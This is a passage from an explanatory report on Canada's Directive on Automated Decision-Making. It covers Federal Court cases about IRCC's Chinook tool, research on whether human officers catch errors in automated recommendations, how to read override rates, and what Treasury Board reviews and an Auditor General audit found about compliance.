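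Mehrara's experience strengthens the objection. Her lawyer had a thousand pages of material and had questioned the officer under oath, but still could not show that Chinook had affected the decision. Few applicants could afford to try. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025) says the prohibitive cost of court challenges restricts access to justice.

The Federal Court has begun a pilot project to speed up study permit cases. According to Law360's *Federal Court offers bar, litigants expedited ‘no-hearing’ judicial review for study permit*, the parties file fewer documents, there is no hearing, and the project takes only non-complex cases. *Juarez Lopez* was one of these cases. The process suits applicants whose refusals are plainly illogical, but it is poorly suited to arguments about software, because those require affidavits and cross-examination.

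The judges keep the burden where it is partly because, without the presumption, officers would have to list and analyze every document in every file to protect their decisions. In *Ardestani*, Justice Aylen relied on an earlier Federal Court of Appeal warning against procedures that would weigh down visa officers, given the number of applications they handle. A refusal is also usually less serious than losing an existing benefit, and a refused applicant can apply again.

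Justice Battista thought the burden should not be heavy when the missing evidence is important. If an officer refuses a student's application without mentioning the study plan, the Federal Court can infer that the officer did not consider it, and the student does not need to see the rest of the department's file. He also thought judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to examine every thought an officer noted while deciding. Administrative Law Matters connects this to the general rule that a decision-maker's deliberations stay private unless there is reason to suspect something unlawful.

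Officers could skim files long before 2018, which also supports the judges' position. A court that examines the reasons will catch careless work whether or not the officer used Chinook. If it dropped the presumption only for Chinook files, as Mehrara asked, two applicants with identical refusals could get different results because their officers had used different software.

If the tool leads an officer to miss something important, a court reviewing the officer's reasons will probably notice the omission. The court is unlikely to notice a problem when the tool changes the outcome but leaves the reasons plausible. Suppose officers refuse 60 of 100 applicants whose files carry a certain flag, and 50 of 100 similar applicants without it. The flag caused ten of the refusals, but all 60 refusal letters may give an adequate reason about money or family ties. A judge reading one file could not tell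 whether it was among those ten. Comparing the two groups would reveal the problem, but IRCC does not keep global statistics on its indicators.

A narrower rule would meet most of the objection. The court could keep the presumption and still expect IRCC to save and produce any flag, score or machine-written summary that an officer saw on the applicant's file. Justice Battista's remarks about risk indicators already lean toward such a rule. IRCC could largely address its privacy concern about the spreadsheets by saving each applicant's row separately.

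Administrative Law Matters doubts that judicial review is the best way to learn how departments use technology, and suggests that critics focus on access-to-information requests and changes to the law. Access requests have already revealed much about IRCC's systems, but they cannot recover a working note that an officer deleted on the day of the decision.

### Whether an applicant could enforce the Directive

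The judgments in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Ardestani*, *Mehrara* and *Juarez Lopez* do not mention the Directive, so they do not decide whether a court could set aside a refusal because a department had breached it. Because the Supreme Court held in *Martineau* that internal directives do not have the force of law, an applicant would have to argue that the breach falls under a ground that courts already recognize.

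The most promising argument is legitimate expectations. If officials make a promise about procedure that is "clear, unambiguous and unqualified", fairness may require them to keep it. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published immigration guidelines had created such an expectation about how the minister would handle a request, so a published policy can be enough even though it is not law. Agraira still lost because he had not shown that officials departed from the guidelines.

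Applicants in the Chinook cases argued unsuccessfully that processing times gave rise to legitimate expectations. Raja relied on a two-week standard on IRCC's website, but the site also warned that applications would probably take longer, and the Federal Court held that this warning qualified any promise. In *Jamali*, the court found that the applicant had not shown that the department's timelines were legally enforceable or clear enough to support an expectation.

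The final-decision rule is a stronger basis for a legitimate expectation than a processing time. The 2023 wording includes no warning that practice may differ, and the question of who decides is procedural. The government could respond that the Directive is addressed to departments and contains no promise to applicants. That argument has some force, but the Treasury Board published the Directive and wrote several of its requirements to benefit the people affected.

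More seriously, the promise covers only Levels III and IV, and every IRCC system with a confirmed rating is at Level II. The woman in Manila would do better to rely on IRCC's own 2022 announcement that officers would continue to make the final decision on all visitor visa applications. If software refused her, she could argue that the department had broken a clear promise about procedure. IRCC could keep that promise without breaking the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which lets officers use automated systems to make decisions but does not require them to. If she won, an officer would decide her application, but she would not be guaranteed a visa, because the doctrine protects only procedure.

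The Directive's duty to notify people might be easier for an applicant to use. It applies from Level II upward, and she could prove a breach by showing that the website and forms never mentioned the system. But she would first have to show that the Directive covers the system, which is uncertain for Chinook. A judge might also conclude that a notice would have changed nothing in her application.

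An applicant can argue fettering without relying on the Directive. An officer with statutory discretion cannot treat a policy as an absolute rule, and the same reasoning should extend to a computer's score. Mehrara's claim failed for lack of evidence, so the argument can still be made. A judge would presumably take it more seriously if a manager had told officers to accept every recommendation, or if the software did not let them record a different result. The Directive could still help an applicant, because a department that had ignored its requirements on human involvement would find it harder to argue that its officers were free to disagree.

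Improper delegation occurs when someone hands over a power that a statute gave to them personally. This would be difficult to argue in immigration, because the Act permits automated decisions. The applicant would have to show that the minister had not made the system available to officers, or that the system went beyond what the Act permits. The argument would be stronger in a benefit program whose statute had no such provision. The Directive would be no defence in such a program, even for a Level I system that it allows to make decisions without a human.

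An applicant could also argue more broadly that the procedure was unfair. Since the agency's choice of procedure is one of the *Baker* factors, a judge could treat the Directive as the government's view of what procedure a high-impact decision requires. The argument would carry little weight in a visa case, where the duty of fairness is low.

The man with the back injury, whose disability benefit application went through a Level III system, would have a stronger case than the applicants in the Chinook cases. He could lose an income rather than a trip, and courts have generally expected more procedure when the stakes are higher. He could also point out that the government itself classed the decision as high-impact and required a person to make it. The Chinook cases would not weaken his case much, since they concern temporary permits and a tool that, according to IRCC, makes no recommendations.

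Parliament could remove most of this uncertainty by putting the final-decision rule in a statute, which is one way to carry out the reform that Administrative Law Matters recommended. A refusal issued by software at Level III would then be unlawful regardless of what the applicant had expected. She would still need records to show that the software made the decision, rather than the officer named in the letter.

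## Whether human deciders catch a system's errors

The final-decision rule protects applicants from a faulty system only if officers notice its faults. Researchers have tested whether people notice such faults in several jobs that resemble a visa or benefits officer's, and the results depend heavily on what the person could see besides the system's output.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias, or undue deference to a system, into errors of omission and errors of commission. A visa officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged bank letter because Chinook showed no risk indicator. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a visa because of a mistaken flag, despite evidence in the file that the flag is wrong.

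Selective override means rejecting a system's advice more often for some groups than for others. For example, if benefits officers overturn recommended approvals twice as often for immigrants as for other applicants with similar files, the immigrants are worse off even though a person made each decision.

People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

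### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

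The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers scored 49% alone, 57% with the least accurate chatbots and 76% with the most accurate ones. To isolate the effect of wrong advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions that were harder than average. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without suggestions, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. Four of the 35 were easy questions, which caseworkers got right at least 75% of the time without suggestions. On these, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That figure is rough because it comes from so few questions, but it suggests that many caseworkers gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

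Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was.

Like a benefits officer's work, the task involves applying complicated rules to someone's circumstances. But these caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. They also had no documents to check, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An officer with the regulations and the applicant's file should do better if she has time to use them.

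### Officials who could check the file

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In 2016 the county gave them software that scores each report from 1 to 20. The software labels some high-scoring reports as mandatory investigations, which workers can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

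A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that received it by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

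The workers therefore corrected many errors but still went along with more than half of the mistaken labels. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The researchers attribute the corrections to the workers' access to the call and the original records, and to their having done the job before the software existed. A visa officer who opens the applicant's documents has similar access, but one who relies on Chinook's columns does not, and a new recruit who has never decided a file without the tool lacks the experience.

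University admissions are closer to visa work in volume and in the kind of judgment they require. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, produced by one of two models chosen at random. In validation tests, each model ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 81% to 88% of the time, but the two gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

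Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers evidently did not simply follow the score. The result rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would still change an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

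Lee and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that oversight works. The officers may have ignored the score, or used it but discounted small differences, and they did not necessarily catch an error in either case. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention. A system that recommends refusing a benefit could have a stronger influence.

The study participants who most resemble benefits officers are eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had them write follow-up questions to claimants and employers on 200 past claims, with AI drafts in some weeks but not others. The drafts saved an average of four seconds, and reviewers who did not know which questionnaires involved AI found no clear difference in quality. The researchers did not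 plant wrong advice, so the trial did not measure whether adjudicators catch errors.

The reviewers preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching. Officials may therefore check a system less carefully on an ordinary working day than in a study.

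### Selective override

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one applicant from each pair. A control group of 460 received no advice, 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a model that used both. The fair model was about 85% accurate at predicting how applicants would perform, and the other model was about 91% accurate.

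Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often. Without advice, they tended to favour women, but the discriminatory model shifted their choices towards men and Germans, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences affected choices about as much with the AI's advice as without it, so the AI seems to have neither strengthened nor removed the biases participants already had. Participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant, including age, gender, nationality and income, so their task was closer to that of an officer deciding from a spreadsheet than to a full visa review.

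A 2019 study by Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations based on a risk score to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

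Discretion can also reduce a disparity. In a separate study of Allegheny County, which Lee and colleagues summarize, hotline workers' decisions narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The final-decision rule allows either result, and a department would have to compare overrides by group to know which one it had.

### Whether the rule protects the system

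Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world, including Canada's Directive, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. A government permits an algorithm that it knows may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for an important decision because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. If people cannot do so reliably, the requirement makes an unfit system look safe and removes the pressure to fix or abandon it.

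The requirement can also shift blame to the people who check the system. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The detective faced discipline, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many processed the notices without proper review because managers set volume targets.

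IRCC's response to the Adé refusal is consistent with this argument. If software invented her job duties, the department's emphasis on the officer's role drew attention away from whoever chose the software.

The argument is weaker against the Directive than against a policy that relies on human review alone, because the Directive also requires peer review and continuing monitoring for a Level III system. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too broad, given the Allegheny evidence, which Green acknowledges as a partial exception.

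One reply is that a human decider can be held accountable. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. A Canadian officer knows that a judge may read her reasons. But few refused applicants go to court, and no applicant challenges an approval. Accountability also works poorly if the officer answers for a system she did not choose and has no time to check.

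An officer can also consider facts that are missing from the system's data. The Allegheny workers, for example, had heard the caller. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from a German research institute, argues that lenders need human judgment because real situations are often too complex for a model. Green accepts that some decisions require individual judgment, but cites experiments in which people gave extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasized. An officer is more likely to use the missing facts well if she reads them before seeing the recommendation.

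A person can also hear an objection. If the man with the back injury explains that his specialist will write a prognosis next month, an officer can wait for the letter, whereas software that scores the file will record it as missing. *Computer Says No* suggests that direct contact with the people affected might make deciders more thorough. This is a good reason to let applicants respond before a refusal, but the final-decision rule does not require it, and visitor visa applicants seldom speak to the officer.

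Green's proposal, which does not leave decisions to software, would require a department to justify the system in writing and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before launch. The AIA partly overlaps with these requirements, but a department can complete it without testing whether its officers catch errors.

### What an effective human decision would need

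Independent access to the file probably matters most, since it distinguishes the Allegheny workers from the caseworkers with the chatbot. The software could withhold its recommendation until the officer had read the documents and recorded a provisional view. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved people's use of algorithmic advice. But the officer would still do nearly all her previous work, so the department would save little time. The department could limit this procedure to likely refusals or a random share of files.

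The officer also needs enough time. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes a maximum workload per shift, which would be more useful than a general instruction to review files carefully. A fixed minimum time per file would work poorly for visa applications, because some have two documents and others have sixty.

Formal authority to override a system is of little use if managers discourage staff from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets. A department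 could also require officers to give a short written reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, so that accepting it is not quicker.

It is sensible to have deciders practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong, but Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations can also make decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians worse at choosing antidepressants.

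The November 2024 draft of the Directive would guarantee the authority to override, but neither the time nor a reading of the original documents.

### How to read an override rate

A 2% override rate can come from an accurate system or from officers who seldom check, because the rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × w)

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and *w* is the share of correct ones they override. Many combinations give the same total. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a benefit.

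| | Accurate system, careful officers | Poor system, passive officers | Accurate system, erratic officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct ones overridden | 2 | 0 | 195 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 180 | 210 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, but the second makes 45 times as many wrong decisions. The third overrides ten times as often as either and does worst. A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake. A high rate can also mean the system is bad. The EDPS checklist treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign that a system is not ready for use.

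The caseworkers in Los Angeles reported rejecting about 30% of the chatbot's suggestions whether it was poor or perfect. If officers did the same, a department could install a much worse model and see almost no change in the rejection rate it logs.

If other officers re-examined 100 accepted recommendations without seeing the first result, they would usually find no errors in the first office and about 18 in the second. The department could also follow the checklist's suggestion and plant files with known errors, provided that no real applicant is affected. Careful officers like those in the first office would catch about 45 of 50 planted errors, while passive officers would catch about five. Re-examining overrides as well would reveal the problem in the third office.

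These checks are easier for benefits than for visas because a doctor's letter either contains a prognosis or doesn't, while two careful officers can disagree about whether a visitor will go home. IRCC would first need to know how often officers disagree on the same files without any software, and count only disagreement above that level as a possible effect of the system. It should also compare override rates for similar applicants of different nationalities, because an overall rate of 2% could be 1% for one group and 6% for another.

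## What compliance reviews have found

No public review is known to have tested whether officers make the final decision in practice in a Level III or IV system. The closest is a 2023 report by the Auditor General, who audits federal departments for Parliament, on an immigration tool that IRCC rates Level II. The auditors found that IRCC had taken the steps the Directive requires before launch but had not monitored how the tool affected applicants afterwards. The other known reviews mostly examined the Directive's wording or counted published assessments.

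### Who checks a department

The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program is responsible for complying with the Directive and for monitoring the program's automated system once it is running. That official also has a reason to want the system launched, because it is supposed to speed up the program. The deputy head is accountable to the Treasury Board for the department's use of automated systems as a whole.

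| Who checks | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant deputy minister | Before launch and on a schedule afterwards | Complete the AIA, apply the safeguards, monitor outcomes |
| Deputy head | Before launch, at Level III | Refuse approval to operate |
| Treasury Board | Before launch at Level IV, or after a breach | Refuse approval, impose sanctions |
| Peer reviewers | Before launch, from Level II | Criticize the system in a review that the department publishes or summarizes |
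| TBS | When a department asks, and when it reviews the Directive | Advise, maintain the AIA, propose amendments |
| Internal auditors | When the department schedules an audit | Report to the deputy head |
| Auditor General | When the office picks the topic | Report to Parliament, recommend changes |
| Privacy Commissioner | Usually after a complaint | Investigate how a department handles personal information, recommend changes |
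| Parliamentary committees | When members choose to study the subject | Question officials, recommend changes |

Peer review is the only routine check by people outside the project. Bitar and colleagues present it partly as a guard against conflicts of interest. At Level IV, the 2023 text requires at least two experts, and any government experts among them must come from one of three federal bodies, such as Statistics Canada. Reviewers can check whether the screens allow an officer to disagree with a recommendation, but they can't observe whether officers ever do, because the review ends before launch, when no officer has used the system on a real file.

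The 2023 Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) text makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for guidance, for maintaining the AIA and for working with departments and other governments on common approaches. It does not mention monitoring departments. However, TBS staff describe themselves as overseeing the Directive, so they may have monitored departments informally or under another policy.

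Frequent reviews limited the time the team responsible for the Directive could spend helping departments apply it. Before 2023 the team had to review the Directive every six months, and the amendments from the first review alone took more than 18 months to finalize. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the team was likely to have one or even two reviews under way at any point in the year.

A department that uses a vendor's software must make sure the government keeps the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to bring in outsiders to do so, so that trade secrets don't prevent a review. For the final-decision rule, though, the software matters less than the department's records of what its officers did. If nobody recorded whether officers opened the documents, testing the software won't show whether they did.

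The Privacy Commissioner's role only partly overlaps with the Directive. If software refused someone a benefit because it used another person's bank balance, the refusal would be a natural subject for a privacy complaint. A complaint that an officer pressed "Confirm" without reading the file would fit less easily, because it concerns how the officer decided.

### Sanctions

The details of sanctions under the Directive are in a separate Treasury Board document, the Framework for the Management of Compliance. According to Bitar and colleagues, the response depends on how serious the breach is. TBS can offer training or work with the department to fix the problem, while more severe responses can include financial penalties for individuals and restrictions on an institution's authorities.

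At the time of the third review, TBS had not disciplined anyone under the Directive, and no later case is known. This is weak evidence that departments comply, because a breach can be punished only if someone discovers it, and the Directive did not expressly require TBS to look for breaches. IRCC's statement to Parliament that nobody had found it in breach is weak evidence for the same reason.

The November 2024 draft would delete the Directive's section on consequences. TBS explained that the parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital, already covers them. If so, the sanctions would remain available, but an official who read only the Directive would no longer see them.

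### The third review

The third review began well before the 2023 amendments. In October 2021, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021) reported on an unpublished version of the review, in which internal reviewers warned that the rules were too narrow. The version that TBS later used for consultation contains the same criticism, mainly because the Directive did not yet protect federal employees.

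It also found problems with the checks themselves. The Directive required departments to publish an AIA but did not say when, so a department could run a system for much of its life before the public saw the assessment. The Directive also required peer review for systems at Level II and above, but it did not say when the review should happen or require departments to publish anything about it. A department could therefore have commissioned a critical review after launch and kept it private without clearly breaking a rule. The 2023 amendments closed both gaps.

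Bitar and colleagues based these findings on the Directive's text and about two years of helping departments apply it. They did not sample decisions or visit a processing office. They recognized that automation bias could undermine the human decision at Levels III and IV, and that a person's involvement would not necessarily prevent discrimination in hiring. But they recommended no change to the final-decision rule and pointed instead to training, which the Directive already required.

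Bitar and colleagues also suggested that Canadians might one day need a way to opt out of decisions that software makes entirely on its own, and that this could require legislation. European data protection law already gives people some protection against such decisions. TBS has not pursued an opt-out in any known text. Such a right would help applicants in a way the final-decision rule does not, because they could invoke it themselves and it would not depend on the department's score.

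### The fourth review

The fourth review treated compliance as a problem in its own right. Its first listed goal was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) did not think it could already verify compliance well enough. The TBS slides do not give a compliance rate or name a department that had fallen short. Like the third review, the fourth studied the rules. Staff decided what it should cover by reading the literature and comparing laws and policies elsewhere, according to the TBS page on the review.

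The Directive requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. In late 2024, more than five years after the Directive took effect, TBS still listed its guidance on this requirement as "upcoming" on the consultation page, a small sign of how far reporting had lagged.

Some of the proposals would have limited what departments could automate. TBS suggested listing unacceptable uses in the companion Directive on Service and Digital. Its examples included police action against a person based only on a predicted probability of crime, and inferring people's emotions to make a decision without human oversight. An auditor checking for either of these uses would have to judge what the officer contributed, because the descriptions include the words "only" and "without human oversight". A ban without such qualifiers would be easier to check than the final-decision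 rule, because the auditor would only have to establish that a department used the system, not how carefully an officer reviewed its output.

TBS also wanted to add a question to the AIA about whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees had already raised problems with a service. A department would then have to acknowledge earlier criticism in a public document before automating the service.

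### The signed compliance summary

The proposal most relevant to oversight was that the assistant deputy minister would approve a compliance summary and send it to TBS before launch. Under the Government of Canada draft, the Chief Information Officer of Canada would also monitor how departments implement the policy and recommend actions to them, and TBS would publish an annual summary on the Open Government Portal.

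A named senior official would have to vouch for each system, and might ask harder questions before signing than before letting a project team post a questionnaire. TBS would also learn of systems before launch. Currently, it can learn of one when a department asks for advice, but departments do not have to ask.

A summary signed before launch can't show how officers later use the system, which is a serious limitation. Suppose the assistant deputy minister for the disability benefit signs the summary in March, when the design has an officer deciding every file, and the system launches in April. By September a backlog has built up, and officers are confirming 150 recommendations a day without opening the medical letters. The summary was accurate when she signed it, and the draft does not require another one. The draft does require the department to keep monitoring outcomes and logging overrides,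 but not to include the results in a summary.

The draft also gives TBS no express power to reject a summary. The department must submit one, and the Chief Information Officer may recommend actions, but the launch does not require TBS's agreement. A department that does not realize the Directive covers its system will not send a summary or complete an AIA.

The annual publication might contain little information. The slides describe it as a summary of the compliance reports, which might list each system and any problems. But the draft wording is "an annual summary of departmental reporting requirements", which TBS could arguably satisfy by describing what departments have to report. The publication would be useful to outsiders if it gave the number of systems at each level, how many summaries TBS had received, and how many arrived after launch.

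It is unconfirmed whether the Treasury Board adopted any of this in June 2025. No annual summary has been found, but the draft set no date for the first one, so TBS has not necessarily missed a deadline.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), published in January, does not mention the new duty. It advises departments to familiarize themselves with the Directive before adopting AI and to set up "robust tracking, assessment and monitoring processes", but the stated purpose of the tracking is to advance promising uses of AI. The guide gives the lead role to each department's chief data officer and does not provide for any outside check. Because the guide covers AI in general, the omission of compliance summaries is only slight evidence that the Board dropped them.

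### The June 2026 deadline

Departments reportedly had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems they had developed or procured before 24 June 2025 into line with the amended Directive. The only known source for this deadline is an article by Button, a firm that helps governments complete Algorithmic Impact Assessments and so has a commercial interest in deadlines.

No official confirmation of the deadline has been found, but the date is plausible. The Government of Canada guide to the Directive's scope is dated 24 June 2025, which fits the publication of the amendments that month. A one-year transition would also match the one existing systems got after the third review. The November 2024 draft had no transition period, so if the deadline is real, the Board added it after the consultation.

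The article may be wrong on some details. Button writes that deputy ministers must personally authorize systems at Levels II and III, but the 2024 draft assigned Level II approval to the assistant deputy minister. Either the final text differs from the draft or the firm made a mistake. The article's statement that direct human intervention becomes mandatory at Level III agrees with both the 2023 text and the draft.

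A transition period would probably not have suspended the final-decision rule. In 2023, existing systems got an extra year to meet only five provisions, on explanations, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus. The human role was not included because it had not changed. If the June 2025 amendments worked the same way, a department with an older Level III system already needed a person to make the final decision, and the deadline would have applied only to new duties. Those might include checking each recommendation for accuracy, if the Board adopted that part of the draft.

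It is not known how many systems met the deadline or what TBS did about any that missed it. None of the 24 Open Government Portal assessments listed earlier has a known release date after December 2025, so there was no visible rush of new assessments in the spring of 2026. But departments may have updated existing entries without changing the release date, or may have had little to update.

### Counts of published assessments

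The earliest checks of departments' conduct were simple counts of AIAs. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board responded that institutions were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow. By the third review there were five. Kaye found 22 in August 2024, and at least 28 are now known.

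These numbers cannot show how many assessments are missing, because nobody publishes a list of the systems that need one. Bitar and colleagues gave innocent explanations for the low count, such as the exclusion of older systems and the pandemic drawing staff away to other work. They also thought that many institutions might not have known about the Directive or which systems it covered, which would be a compliance problem.

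Kaye's interviews about the AIA process were not designed to find breaches either, and they say little about how officers decide files.

### The Auditor General's report on permanent residence

*Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, is the only known outside audit to use the Directive as a standard. The auditors examined whether IRCC processed applications promptly in eight permanent residence programs during 2022. The Directive was one of many sources for their criteria, and they applied it to one tool.

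IRCC introduced that tool, which approves eligibility in routine spousal applications, in April 2021. The auditors found that IRCC had assessed the tool's results as the Directive requires and had completed a peer review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus. IRCC also had a quality assurance plan to check that the tool reached the same decision an officer would.

This is reassuring about the paperwork. The auditors reported that IRCC had a plan to compare the tool with officers, but they did not report the results. Agreement with officers would also be a limited test, because a tool can share their mistakes.

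IRCC had intended to give officers some of the time the tool saved, so that all applicants would wait about equally long. This did not happen, and IRCC did not monitor for it after launch.

| | Tool passed eligibility | Officer assessed eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Share of applications finalized | 67% | 51% |
| Share left waiting | 33% | 49% |

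Applications the tool had passed moved faster because finishing them helped the department meet its admission targets. The department knew this but had no plan to reduce the difference. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea passed automatically more often and waited less than average.

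The Office of the Auditor General of Canada said that the applications the tool sends to officers may be more complex because of conditions in the applicant's country, in which case many would have taken longer even without the tool. IRCC had not examined how much of the delay came from complexity, so neither it nor the auditors could separate that from the tool's effect. IRCC also did not collect the data on applicants' race needed to look for racial disparities, although it had promised to monitor for unequal outcomes by March 2024.

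It is less clear whether the lack of monitoring broke the Directive. The text published in April 2023 requires departments to monitor a system's outcomes to guard against unintentional results, and a growing gap between two groups of applicants seems to be such a result. But the audit covered 2022, when an earlier text applied, and the auditors did not call the lack of monitoring a breach. They recommended that IRCC examine the differences and reduce them as far as possible, including by assigning more staff to manual processing, and IRCC agreed.

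The dates also illustrate the third review's concern about late publication. The tool was in use from April 2021, but the Open Government Portal dates its AIA to August 2021. Publishing an assessment four months after launch would breach the 2023 text. In 2021 the Directive did not clearly set a deadline for publication, and IRCC may have completed the assessment before posting it.

### The human decision in the audit

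The report states that an officer reviews every application for admissibility and makes the final decision. This statement is part of the chapter's background on how the tool works. It is not an audit finding, and the auditors did not report testing it.

The reviewers read a representative sample of 408 backlogged applications from the eight programs, an average of 51 per program, to find out why applications stalled. For example, 53% had waited for staff to verify documents and prepare the file, and 15% had waited for an officer to assess admissibility. The sample was large enough to estimate such shares to within ten percentage points. It shows how long files sat untouched, but not how carefully officers eventually read them.

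IRCC uses electronic codes to direct applications to staff. Among nearly 6,000 applications, the auditors found 57 (about 1%) assigned to the codes of people who no longer worked there. All 57 were delayed, by between four and 22 months, and IRCC reassigned them during the audit. None had been wrongly decided, but the finding still has some bearing on the final-decision rule. An auditor of that rule should not assume that a code on a file means a person is working on it.

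The audit also left out temporary residence, so it did not cover Chinook or the triage of visitor visas. The woman in Manila could not use it to find out how an officer handled her application.

### What happened after the audit

In testimony to the House of Commons in October 2023, the audit office repeated its finding that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had not sufficiently monitored whether the tool produced different results for different groups. IRCC prepared a briefing on the audit for the House immigration committee in February 2024. It is unclear whether the department has since narrowed the gap in waiting times.

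Parliamentary committees have had mixed success on automation. The immigration committee's recommendations led Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada to promise an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Chinook, but the assessment has not appeared. A committee can call officials back to explain a broken promise, but its members need to remember the promise and find time to follow up.

The Auditor General may return to the subject indirectly, through an update on past audits listed for 2026 in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Our work*. The office tries to repeat its original measurements when it can, and an updated comparison of waiting times would show whether IRCC acted on the recommendation. As of 3 November 2026, none of the office's planned federal audits was specifically about AI or automated decisions, though the list can change. The Office of the Auditor General of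 Ontario has already done such an audit. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) looked at how the provincial public service approves and monitors its AI systems, which the federal Directive does not cover.

A federal audit of the final-decision rule would need a system at Level III or IV to examine, and none is confirmed at either level. Auditors could start with the 14 published assessments whose levels are unconfirmed, and ask departments for any others at Level III or IV. If the disability benefit software were at either level, they could take 200 refusals and check whether any letter went out before an officer acted. This would test the most literal reading of the rule, that a person must make the final decision, and ordinary system logs should be enough to do it.

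Auditors could check whether the officer had opened the medical evidence before deciding, but only if the department had chosen to record that step. Chinook does not record it, so an audit of that tool would have to rely on watching officers work or asking them.
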